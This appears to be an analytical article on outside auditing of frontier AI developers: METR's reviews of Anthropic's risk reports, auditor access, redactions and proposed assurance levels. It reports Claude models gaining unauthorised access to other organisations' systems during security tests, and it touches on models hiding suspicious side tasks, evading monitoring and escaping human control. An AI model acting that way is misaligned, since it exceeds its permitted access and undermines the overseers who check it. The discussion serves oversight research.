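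Anthropic's answers to METR's questions gave information that was missing from the finished report, and they changed several of METR's findings. Anthropic had scanned the tasks used in training for signs that they rewarded seeking power. METR first rated the information about this scan a significant issue, then downgraded it to a minor one after Anthropic sent more results. Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, which staff had then given a basic check by hand. It added that flaws in one experiment had probably made the model look better at hiding suspicious side tasks than it was. This slightly reduced METR's worry about the model, but slightly increased its suspicion that other experiments had undiscovered flaws.

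A reviewer can agree with a conclusion without accepting the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different section of an Anthropic report, on the risk that models up to Opus 4.6 would automate research and development, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Aviation authorities apply a similar standard. To get approval, an applicant must show that the software meets its requirements, even if the inspector thinks it probably does. But METR can't withhold approval, and Anthropic had no legal duty to satisfy it.

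Preparing evidence for an outside reviewer can uncover problems before the reviewer reads it. In July, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, because an error had left the tests connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

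METR wrote in March that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The January incident happened in a test before release, so it doesn't contradict that statement. But it shows that the value of a clean record as evidence depends on how thoroughly people have looked for incidents.

### More access, less to publish

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, says this arrangement raises questions about independence. The October review of misalignment predates the arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, shows what a reviewer can do with much more information.

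METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the evidence included test scores of unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before November 2025, though rates of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

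The private version of Anthropic's August report expressed less certainty than the public one. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because Anthropic used a threshold for the risk from automated R&D. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

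Readers can check little of the November review, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The lightweight October review had no redactions. The public therefore had to take far more on trust in November, even though METR's staff knew far more by then. METR could at least state where redactions affected its conclusions, so readers know roughly which parts they can't check.

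### How much an auditor needs to see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only query a model and read its answers will miss too much. A failure may appear only with an input that the auditor never thinks to try, and an answer doesn't reveal how the model arrived at it. White-box access, by contrast, lets auditors examine a model's weights and internal activity, search for failures more efficiently and retrain the model to see what it can do. The paper also covers "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built and used the model, such as its data, documentation and internal test results.

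METR's experience particularly supports the case for giving auditors access to documents and staff. Its reviewers learned of the failed scan and the flawed experiment this way, and could not have found them by querying Claude. These reviews give weaker support for access to weights, since METR reached its November conclusions without even querying the unreleased models. But METR was assessing a company's research in that review, and an auditor looking for a backdoor would have much more use for the weights.

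Developers have serious reasons to withhold some information. Leaked weights would let anyone run the model without its safeguards, and details of monitoring could help someone evade it. In March, METR examined the five passages that Anthropic had cut from its public report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing them would have done Anthropic some harm without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, although part of one passage could have been released with little harm.

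In November, Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If faster development is dangerous, there is a safety reason to withhold such information, but a company would also want to withhold it for commercial reasons. An outsider can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

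Most of these reasons concern publication and apply much less to a confidential reviewer. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors work through restricted interfaces, or on the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements like those in other audited industries. Cryptographic proofs could confirm a test score without revealing the model's weights, but they could not confirm a judgement about what the score means.

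*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels based on how thorough an audit is, unlike aviation's levels A to E, which are based on how severe a failure would be. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods designed to work even if the company tries to deceive them. These labels would let readers see immediately that a review of one document is weaker evidence than months of access to staff and records. California legislators have considered the related problem of auditors' competence. OpenAI has backed two bills there, SB 813 on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

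Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. She is right that an audit can't supply a missing requirement, but METR's reviews show that auditors can do useful work before the science is settled, by pointing out where the evidence for a claim is weak.

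OpenAI's safety cases, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), partly answer her objection. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The review before staff use is the more important addition because, as Brinsa points out, a model can already be helping to develop its successor inside a laboratory while outsiders know only the model before it. A safety case at that point obliges OpenAI to state its claims while it can still hold the model back. An outside reviewer could grade those claims one by one, as METR did in March, if OpenAI shared both the argument and the evidence behind it.
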